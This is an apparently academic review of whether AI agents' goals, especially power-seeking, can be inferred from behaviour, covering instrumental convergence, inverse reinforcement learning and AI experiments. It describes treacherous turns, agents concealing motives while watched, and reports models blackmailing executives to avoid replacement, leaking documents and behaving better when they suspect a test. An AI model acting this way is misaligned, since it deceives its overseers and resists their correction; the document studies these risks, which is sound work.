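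Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. His agents maximise expected utility, and he assumes almost nothing about their values except that they prefer some outcomes to others. In his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it keeps every prospect it had and gains at least one more. A prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney proved that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose greater power. If the new prospects extend the old ones in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to do so.

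Gallow objected that such results come too easily if "power" just means an ability to get what one wants that has no downsides. Tarsney replies that his results also have consequences for the downsides an agent will accept, because an agent that strictly prefers more power will run at least some risk to get it. But agents that all prefer more power can differ widely in how much risk they will take. Suppose that an agent's present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful position is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent will try for the more powerful position if the chance of failure is below one third. If that position is worth only 0.61, the agent will try only if the chance of failure is below about 1.6%.

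Tarsney's simplest definition of power does not cover most real choices, because they open some prospects and close others. He also tried counting one set of prospects as more powerful if it contains a copy of the other, with the outcomes relabelled, and something more. The bias toward power can then disappear. Suppose that one action gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. A second action lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second action offers more power by this definition, but an agent will prefer that action only if it likes the second outcome better than the first, which is as likely as not for an agent with random goals.

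Tarsney concludes that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Observers may therefore have the most trouble telling benign and expansionist agents apart when a mistake would do the most harm.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal also loses its reason to pursue it, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it still has. A critic quoted in an online discussion of the paper replied that people will probably still build agents that prefer to keep their present values, partly because humans are roughly like that and current AI systems seem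 to be a bit like that too.

This dispute affects what operators can learn from an agent's response to retraining. If expansionists reliably protected their goals, an agent that willingly accepted new ones would probably not be an expansionist. But accepting retraining is weaker evidence of this if an expansionist can give up its goals without being irrational. Bostrom himself listed exceptions to goal preservation. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be more willing to make deals with it.

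Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the inference from random goals to the goals of trained agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, but his not having them isn't a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of permutations of his values that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same holds for a superintelligent agent with a reasonable ability to learn values.

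He also shows that Turner's result depends on how one describes the options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the example with A, B and C, dividing A into ten end states would make the first action optimal for 10 of every 12 reward functions, up from one in three.

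One could reply that an agent would value all ten kinds of sheep-counting about equally, so they should not count as ten separate chances. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But anyone who accepts it can no longer infer an agent's likely behaviour just by counting states, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. Turner and colleagues had noted that some reward assignments may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. Even so, they thought designers might find it hard to avoid the ones that encourage harmful power-seeking.

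Thorstad's evidence that training will produce good values is limited. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan, but an agent's account of what it would do is no more reliable than a government's assurance that its aims are defensive. Whether training can reliably produce benign agents remains unsettled, and Tarsney says he is unsure how hard it will be.

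### Same goals, different acts and amounts

Even if the convergence thesis is true, it doesn't settle how similarly agents would behave. Convergence could mean that agents share instrumental goals, perform the same acts, or pursue those goals to the same degree. Thorstad draws a related distinction between three claims: that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, that agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

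Agents can share an instrumental goal and still act differently. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. A bank robber and a bank clerk both want money, but it's easy to tell them apart by how they get it.

Agents may also perform the same kind of act to very different degrees. Most people work for pay, but few try to become billionaires and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Suppose more computers would raise one agent's chance of success from 50% to 90%, and another's from 98% to 98.01%. If any increase counts, the computers would promote both agents' goals,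 but the second agent would have little reason to make an effort to get them.

An agent's goal may also limit the harm it is willing to do. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100, and seizing a hospital's computers would raise its chance of success from 80% to 95%, so the seizure is worth 15 to it. If it counts the harm to patients as a loss of 50, it leaves the computers alone, whereas an agent that gives the harm no weight seizes them.

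Caring about patients will not restrain an agent that cares much more about its task. If it values the task at 1,000, the seizure is worth 150, and a loss of 50 is no longer enough to stop it. Thorstad describes two such failures on the scale of human disempowerment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent gives too little weight to the harm. In *rapid swamping*, it cares so much about some other goal that the harm no longer changes its decision. An agent whose goal forbids such harm outright would refuse however much it valued the task. A benign agent that weighs the harm but does not forbid it could behave well for years and then seize something it should not have, because the stakes had risen.

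Benign and expansionist agents may be easiest to tell apart when they use their resources for their final goals. Two agents that each buy a data centre look the same until one uses it to study proteins and the other uses it to break into power stations. But an observer may have to wait a long time for this. If an agent's resources double every year and it cares as much about later results as earlier ones, it does better to keep reinvesting, whatever its goal. An agent with a deadline, such as one delivering milk, has to reveal its purpose sooner.

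Training can also lead an agent to value a means as an end. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained where resources were scarce might similarly come to want resources for their own sake. It would act like any other agent while resources were scarce, and would act differently only after it had more than its task required.

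### When is an agent safe enough?

Bostrom thought that a benign agent that wants resources only to protect itself or its work might never stop acquiring them. In one of his examples, a superintelligent agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build stronger defences there. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made them correctly, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

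The condition about cost is important. Suppose the paperclip agent values success at 100 and has a 1% chance of having made an error. Each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance, so the first is worth 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If a check uses resources worth 0.05 to the agent, it stops after two. If it values success at a million, which is 10,000 times as much, it makes only four more checks.

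Protecting oneself against a rival is different. In the resource contest described earlier, an actor that valued survival a hundred times as much acquired 19 times the resources. Each additional unit improves protection against a rival much more slowly than it improves protection against one's own mistakes, so the actor acquires more before further units stop being worthwhile. A desire for security is therefore easier to satisfy when the danger is error or accident than when it is an opponent that may also grow stronger.

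A fall in the cost of resources can have the same effect as a rise in the value of survival. If units in that contest cost a hundredth as much, the actor would again acquire 19 times as many, even though it valued survival no more than before. Bostrom expected the cost of resources in space to fall steeply once an agent could launch a self-copying probe. He thought the agent could then keep gathering resources indefinitely, even with rapidly diminishing returns.

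But even with better technology, an agent that cares about people may still have a reason not to harm them. It might claim thousands of empty star systems and leave every inhabited one alone, while an expansionist of the same size might begin with the inhabited ones. The amount an agent had acquired would then be a poor guide to its goals, and it would be better to look at whom it had taken things from.

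### Good behaviour from a weak agent

Expansionists can also behave like benign agents when they are too weak to get what they want by force. Bostrom described an agent that promotes human welfare because this is currently its best way to calculate more digits of pi. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This is usually called a *treacherous turn*, a term from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The agent resembles an expansionist that cooperates in the first round of Kydd's game because it has more to gain in the second.

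The agent in Bostrom's example has a limitless wish for more digits and is indifferent to people, but it does not value control for its own sake. A treacherous turn therefore does not prove that an agent wanted domination from the start, though the difference may matter little to its victims.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the convergent drives are less threatening when an AI system is not confident of defeating humanity, because it then has less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation. He thought the choice depends mainly on how much the system expects to gain from each. Suppose an expansionist and an indifferent agent both value taking control at 100 and failure at 0. Cooperation is worth 10 to the expansionist and 40 to the indifferent agent, which can do much of its work in peace. The expansionist will try to take control if its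 chance of success is above 10%, and the indifferent agent if its chance is above 40%. A third agent also values cooperation at 40 but cares about people. The harm to them lowers its value for taking control from 100 to 30, so it never tries.

| Chance of taking control | Expansionist | Indifferent agent | Agent that cares about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
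| 25% | Tries to take control | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 60% | Tries to take control | Tries to take control | Cooperates |

At 5%, an observer could not tell the three agents apart. An observer who saw an agent cooperate at 25% could rule out this expansionist but would still not know whether the agent cared about people or was indifferent to them.

The table treats each decision as the agent's last. An expansionist with a 25% chance of success now would do better to wait if it expected that chance to rise to 60% and thought it had more than about a 42% chance of surviving until then with its goals intact. This calculation ignores whatever it would gain from cooperating in the meantime. If operators often replace or retrain their agents, an expansionist has less reason to wait and may reveal itself while it is still weak.

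An expansionist may also reveal itself by overestimating its strength. If it believed its chance of success was 15% when it was really 5%, it would make an attempt and usually fail. Operators could learn a great deal about that agent from the attempt, but much less about agents that had not tried, because an expansionist that judged its chances more accurately would still be cooperating.

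## Can motives be recovered from conduct in principle?

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward and the agent learns how to earn it. Theorists usually assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows what the agent would do in every state and what each action leads to. If this observer cannot tell two reward functions apart, a real one will not be able to do so by watching for longer.

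An agent may behave differently when its environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that to predict its behavior in a new environment, an observer may need to know its actual rewards, not just some rewards that fit its past conduct. A government has the same problem with a rival that is weak or frightened now but may be neither in ten years.

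### Many rewards for one pattern of conduct

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state, Pπ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and Pa holds them under action a. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality means that the agent cannot do better by taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

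Usually many reward functions meet this condition, and a reward of zero everywhere always does. Every policy is equally good under that reward, so any behavior is optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more troublesome example, in which an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y along the way. If y is a store of resources and x is where the agent uses them, an observer cannot tell whether the agent wants resources only as a means or also for their own sake.

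### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn. They proved that one family of additions never changes which conduct is best. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The same policies remain optimal, whatever the probabilities of moving between states, as long as the agent's discount factor is γ.

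This follows from adding up the extra rewards along any path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Every later potential also cancels, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so all its options lose the same amount.

Consider an agent that can be poor or rich in resources. A "producer" values only what resources lead to. It pays 2 to acquire them and then gets output worth 1 in every period that it keeps them. Let γ be 0.9, and set the potential at 0 for being poor and 10 for being rich. Adding the shaping term turns the producer's rewards into those of a "collector":

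| Move | Producer | Shaping term | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor to poor** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Poor to rich** | −2 | +9 | 7 |
| **Rich to rich** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Rich to poor** | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The collector earns nothing by keeping and using its resources. It receives 7 for acquiring them and loses 10 if it gives them up. Yet it acts exactly as the producer does. Starting poor, each expects a total of 7 from acquiring resources and 0 from staying poor. Once rich, the producer expects 10 from keeping its resources and 6.3 from giving them up and acquiring them again. For the collector, the same choices yield an expected 0 and −3.7. Giving up its resources would leave either one 3.7 worse off, so neither would do it for a one-off payment of less than that.

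The penalty for losing resources is essential because without it, an agent with the producer's rewards plus a bonus of 9 for each acquisition would do best to acquire resources, throw them away and acquire them again. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to added rewards that do not come from a potential. They also proved that any change other than adding rewards that come from a potential or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may alter which policy is optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

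Not every greedy agent can pass for a producer. Suppose a "hoarder" has the same acquisition cost but gets 3, not 1, for each period that it is rich. It also acquires resources and keeps them, so it looks the same in this small world. But it would refuse any payment below 7.5, while the producer and the collector would both accept 5. An offer of 5 would therefore distinguish the hoarder from the producer, but not the collector from the producer.

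### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. In the maze, the observer can add walls so that y no longer lies on a shortest path to x. If the agent still goes out of its way to visit y, it values y. The observer can use further mazes to find out how much the agent values it. In one of their examples, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

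Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can make any action lead to any state needs few experiments to recover an agent's rewards. The observer first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, knowing it will stay forever in the one it chooses. The observer then offers a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent accepts the gamble only when the chance of the best state is above 60%, the other state's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. The observer can test many states at once and halve its uncertainty each time. For a thousand states, about 30 experiments would place every reward within a thousandth of the full range.

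This method can separate means from ends because it cuts a situation off from everything it normally leads to. An agent that wants resources only to build something would take almost any gamble over being stuck with resources it could never use. The guarantee test for countries, described earlier, works similarly by changing what a country has to fear if it does not expand.

Real observers have far less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. On average, even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. They proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and proved that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

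Even unlimited experiments cannot reveal the units or zero point of an agent's rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same conduct in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and has merely happened to act as if it had goals. Neither limit matters much for telling a security-seeker from an expansionist.

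More importantly, Amin and Singh's method assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, keeps the same rewards throughout, and attaches those rewards to states. The collector violates the last assumption because its rewards depend on gaining and losing resources, not on having them. The shaping theorem implies that the collector and the producer would act alike in all of Amin and Singh's environments if the discount factor stayed at 0.9. The method therefore identifies motives partly by excluding agents like the collector.

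### Changing how much the future matters

A different discount factor can distinguish the collector from the producer. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the producer's future output is worth only 1 in total. That is less than the 2 it gives up to acquire resources, so it stays poor, as it does whenever γ is below two thirds. The collector still receives 7 for acquiring resources, so it acquires them at every value of γ.

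An observer might produce such a change without altering the agent. A discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance in each period that the agent's activity will end. If the agent believed that this chance had risen to 50%, it would stop seeking resources if it were the producer but not if it were the collector, provided that neither minds ending in itself.

Cao and colleagues derived a general result of this kind for agents that choose better actions more often but take every action sometimes. They first showed how little one policy reveals. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) the probability that this leads to s′, and λ the randomness of its choices. The observer can pick any value v(s) it likes for each state, and the reward

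f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

will then reproduce the agent's policy exactly. With two states and two actions there are four unknown rewards, but the agent's choice probabilities supply only two independent numbers. The observer cannot tell whether the agent likes an action for itself or for where it leads.

A second policy can supply the missing numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies determine the rewards up to the addition of a constant, provided the two environments differ enough that only a uniform shift in the values of states is consistent with both policies. In the two-state world above, any two different discount factors meet this condition. Unlike Amin and Singh's method, this one also determines the units of the rewards, because Cao and colleagues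 assume that the observer knows λ and can therefore infer the strength of a preference from the randomness of the choice.

However, a change in transition probabilities does not always distinguish the collector from the producer. Suppose each attempt to acquire resources carries a penalty of 2 and succeeds only 10% of the time. The producer stops trying, because an attempt is now worth at most 0.9. A collector that receives its bonus of 9 for trying continues, but one that receives it only for succeeding also stops. The theorem covers only rewards that depend on a state and an action, so it assumes that the bonus for trying stays the same when the odds change.

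Sometimes one agent can provide enough variation. If it has a known deadline, the future matters less to it as the deadline approaches, so its choices may change. Cao and colleagues showed that such changes are enough to recover a reward that does not vary over time, provided that the observer knows what the agent receives at the deadline, the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps, and its possible paths are varied enough.

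Two environments that differ only slightly are of little practical use under any of these schemes. The equations may have a unique solution in theory, but small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred rewards. Changing γ from 0.90 to 0.89 would meet the formal condition in the two-state world, but both agents would keep acquiring resources, and an observer with limited data might notice no difference.

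### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited data of various kinds. Their results for a single environment include the following:

| What the observer has | What it cannot determine |
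|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change in rewards that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The choice probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Shaping, and how rewards vary among the possible outcomes of one action |
| The paths that such an agent takes | The same, and all rewards for moves it can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between any two pieces of a path | Only rewards for impossible moves |

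Comparisons made with occasional errors reveal more about preferences than error-free ones. If someone who sometimes errs prefers one path to another 73% of the time, and the second path to a third 88% of the time, the second gap in value is about twice as large as the first under the usual model of such errors. Someone who never errs would choose the better path every time in both cases, which would reveal the order of the paths but not the size of the gaps. Inferring those sizes requires the right model of the errors and honest answers, which an expansionist asked to compare two futures might not give.

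Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the observer's goal. Skalse and colleagues note that someone who only wants to compute the best policy for the same environment can often ignore it, because the same actions are best under all the remaining reward functions. Predicting conduct in a new environment is much harder.

Agents with different motives can act alike when the outcomes of their actions are uncertain. Suppose that when an agent takes over a mine, its neighbour suffers half the time. One agent values the mine at 5 either way. Another values it at 10 if the neighbour suffers and at 0 otherwise, so its average is also 5. The two would act alike as long as the odds stayed the same. If someone found a way to take over the mine without harming the neighbour, the first agent would use it and the second would have no interest in it.

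Skalse and colleagues proved that such uncertainty can be almost unlimited. If the odds of the outcomes change for some set of actions, then for any choice of average rewards for those actions, some reward function fits all the earlier data and gives exactly those averages. In the mine example, values of 105 when the neighbour suffers and −95 when it does not would fit just as well. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, so this particular uncertainty disappears if one assumes that the agent cares only about the state it is in and the action it takes. But a malicious agent cares about the outcome by definition, so that assumption may exclude the motive the observer was worried about.

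Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the uncertainty. An operator can do this with an AI agent by resetting it and running it in thousands of variations of the same situation. Nobody can do the same with states, for example by rerunning July 1914 with a weaker Russia.

### Unknown irrationality

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, whatever process turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and must infer the reward function and the planner from it.

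Without assumptions about how an agent plans, any reward function is compatible with any policy, since some planner will always connect the two. Take a state that keeps conquering its neighbours. It may want conquest and plan well. It may want peace but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would bring peace. Or it may have a planner that produces conquest whatever it wants. Observing the state in more environments does not necessarily help, because each explanation can also account for the new conduct.

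The simplest explanation of an agent's conduct need not be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given reward function and planner. Any program that reproduces the agent's conduct must contain roughly as much information as the conduct itself, and some absurd explanations need hardly more. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does and takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing two signs also turns a program for an agent that pursues what it wants into one for an agent that wants the opposite and acts against what it wants, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

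One conjecture is that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify an agent's biases in detail. The results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, as ordinary languages can.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing one, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People routinely agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If officials do too, two governments could study the same record and reach different conclusions without either making a logical mistake.

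In practice, observers can largely ignore the self-thwarting state, but they do have to consider ordinary incompetence. Germany's choice of the Schlieffen Plan, described earlier, fits either expansionist aims or poor military analysis. An observer could look at how well the same general staff planned where its aims were not in doubt, such as in running railways on time, but would then have to make the modest normative assumption that this competence carried over to grand strategy. Other researchers have inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, by assuming in advance which biases to look for.

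### Fear and greed in a rational player

Beliefs can hide a motive even when the player makes no mistakes. In the notation used earlier, a player thinks that its rival will cooperate with probability p, prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting it by b, and loses w by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is

D = pb − (1 − p)w.

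An observer who sees only the player's choices learns at most the value of D, which gives one equation, too few to solve for both p and b.

Suppose that w is 1. A security-seeker with b = 1 that sees a 30% chance of cooperation has D = −0.4. A player that is 90% sure of cooperation but values exploiting the other side a third of a point more than mutual cooperation also has D = −0.4. If both choose with the kind of noise that Cao and colleagues assume, and λ = 1, each cooperates about 40% of the time. An unlimited record of such rounds would not distinguish the first player, which is afraid, from the second, which is greedy.

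The observer needs a situation in which it knows what the player believes. The simplest is one where the rival has already cooperated and the player has seen it. Then p is 1 and D equals b. The frightened player now cooperates 73% of the time and the greedy one 42%, hardly more than before. But someone has to cooperate first and risk exploitation to create this situation. With the payoffs used earlier, a security-seeker gains on average by moving first if its trust is above one third, assuming the other player responds rationally. Below that, it loses on average, so the test is worthwhile only if the information has some further use.

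Asking players about their beliefs takes less effort but is easier to get wrong. Yoder and Haynes paid their subjects to guess an opponent's type, but trusting an opponent's motive is different from predicting its next move. Answers to either question are also of little use when the player gains by seeming frightened.

Beliefs and rewards can be hard to separate in a single learner too. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that starts with matching estimates of each state's value. He proved that the two update their estimates in the same way throughout learning and, under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, behave indistinguishably. In the two-state world, one learner might receive the collector's reward for becoming rich, while another receives only the producer's rewards but starts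 out believing that being rich is worth 10. When the first learner first acquires resources, it gets 7 more than it expected. The second loses 2 but reaches a state it values at 10, worth 9 after discounting, so its result also exceeds its expectation by 7. An observer who watched both learn from the beginning could not tell which one was rewarded for acquiring resources.

### When the agent knows it is being observed

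An agent that knows someone is trying to infer its goals may help by acting in ways that reveal them. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an AI system act in the same environment, and the person can choose actions that show the system what to value. But Amin, Jiang and Singh observed in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that earlier work on this idea considered only a single environment, where different rewards may still fit the same conduct.

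A benign AI agent could use the same approach to reassure its operators. In the maze, an agent that values only x could take a detour around the resource store at y. Suppose the detour lowers an agent's payoff by 1, y is worth 3 to an agent that wants it, and the observer's good opinion is worth 2 to either kind of agent. The agent that wants only x makes the detour, because it gives up 1 to gain 2. The agent that also wants y does not, because it would give up 4 (the detour plus y) to gain 2. The detour is a costly signal, and it distinguishes the two kinds of agent only if the observer's good opinion is worth between 1 and 4.

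An agent with something to hide will also forgo a gain when its observers' good opinion is worth more to it. Suppose an expansionist AI agent can take something worth 1 to it, but would lose 5 if its operators saw it do so and restricted it. It holds back whenever it thinks the chance of being seen is above 20%. An observer who applied Amin and Singh's method without accounting for that risk would conclude that the agent did not want the thing. Further tests of the same kind would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Skalse and colleagues note that their results, too, depend on the agent producing its behaviour in the way the observer assumes.

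Inconsistent conduct may sometimes expose such an agent. Under the theorem of Cao and colleagues, an observer may find that no single reward function fits the agent's conduct in two environments, and could then infer that one of the observer's own assumptions was false. This might catch an agent that held back only under obvious supervision, but not one that held back everywhere because it thought it might be under observation anywhere, since its conduct would be consistent.

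The observer could instead treat its own presence as part of the environment. The agent's choice then depends on the gain offered, the chance it assigns to being seen and what it expects to lose if it is. If the observer knew the last two, it could raise the gain until an expansionist would find it worth taking. In the example, an agent that put the chance of being seen at 50% would refuse any gain up to 2.5. But the observer usually has to guess what the agent believes about being watched, just as a government has to guess how frightened its rival is. And an agent waiting for a treacherous turn may expect to gain so much later that nothing the observer could safely offer would tempt it now.

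## What do experiments with AI agents show about fear and ambition as motives?

Many of the best-known experiments with AI agents cannot distinguish fear from ambition, even though researchers can often read the agents' reasoning as well as watch their conduct. In some, the experimenters assigned the agents a motive. In others, an agent that wanted only to finish its task would have behaved just like one that wanted to survive.

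### Simulated crises

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary nations. The nations tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. A frightened state would give such reasons, but so would an expansionist pretending to be frightened. The models, which included GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

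In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both choose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model assesses its rival and forecasts the rival's next move. It also announces its own intended move but is free to make a different one. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves.

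Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to its starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2's conduct depended most on the situation. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

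These games are poorly suited to telling fear from ambition, because the design assigned both motives. Payne made one state the aggressor, with instructions to press for advantage, and the other the defender. One leader's profile listed avoiding war among his main concerns, while the other's listed prestige, ideology and personal legacy. Some scenarios involved fear of a first strike or the collapse of a regime, and others a contest for resources. Payne reports that aggressors escalated faster in the scenarios about rising and declining powers, so the assigned motive did affect conduct, but this doesn't show which motive a model would act on if none were assigned.

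The rules also give a security-seeker little to aim for. A state gains territory by escalating further than its rival, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, unlike in a stag hunt. Payne assumed the models would seek security for their states, but notes that the code does not make this explicit.

Still, the situation alone cannot explain the models' behaviour, because they responded very differently to the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. When Claude played Gemini in that scenario, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and the game ended after 16 turns.

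This difference could come from the models' goals or from their expectations of their rivals. Payne recorded the models' forecasts, which helps to separate the two. On a scale where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' escalation by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated it by 55. GPT-5.2 may therefore have held back partly because it expected too little escalation from its rivals, and Gemini may have escalated partly because it expected too much.

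Claude's conduct is harder to attribute to fear. Its forecasts were almost unbiased, with an average error of 6 points in one direction. In games without a deadline, Claude recognised that GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it threatened, but escalated anyway. A security-seeker that expects restraint should hold back, so this looks like expansionism. But Claude was playing a contest that it could win only at its rival's expense. In one game it wrote, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." Its conduct is good evidence of how it understood that role, but we can infer little from it about what Claude would want outside the game.

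The game also shows how conduct can mislead an opponent. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the affected model was told. GPT-5.2 twice appeared to start an all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. A rival that saw only actions would have drawn the same conclusion about both models.

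The models' stated reasons deserve some weight. Each model had to write its assessment before it chose an action, and the simulation fed that assessment into the next step, so the reasoning was not simply made up afterwards. Claude wrote that it would stop short of all-out war, and it always did. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

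Some of the reasons the models gave also came from their instructions. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", but its briefing had described the leader it was playing as unpredictable. With only 21 games across seven scenarios, Payne could not establish most of the differences between models with much statistical confidence.

### Varying the suspected motive

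Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, came closer to testing motives in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It placed 16 models from several companies in fictional businesses, where each could read and send email. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model, and they also contained compromising information about him. Anthropic separately varied two possible reasons for misconduct, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the fictional company's new direction.

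When they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Most models simply did their work when they faced neither. A conflict of goals alone still led to some misconduct. In a second scenario, models sometimes leaked confidential documents even though nobody was threatening to replace them.

In the most informative condition, the model faced replacement but had no conflict of goals with the fictional company it worked for. Anthropic gave the model no explicit goal, and the company's messages said that the new system would have the same priorities and perform better. An agent that cared only about the company's work would have had no reason to object, but most models still resorted to blackmail in some runs.

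This result seems to point to self-preservation, but it has the same weakness as the guarantee test for states. A successor with the same aims in effect guarantees that the agent's work will continue, and an agent may refuse a guarantee because it does not believe it. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the successor's priorities. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or made up an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

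Suspecting a test may also change how a model behaves. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so the figures do not prove that the beliefs caused the difference. A model inclined to blackmail might also be more likely to treat the situation as real. But if the beliefs did matter, a model that recognises most tests will look more harmless in them than it is.

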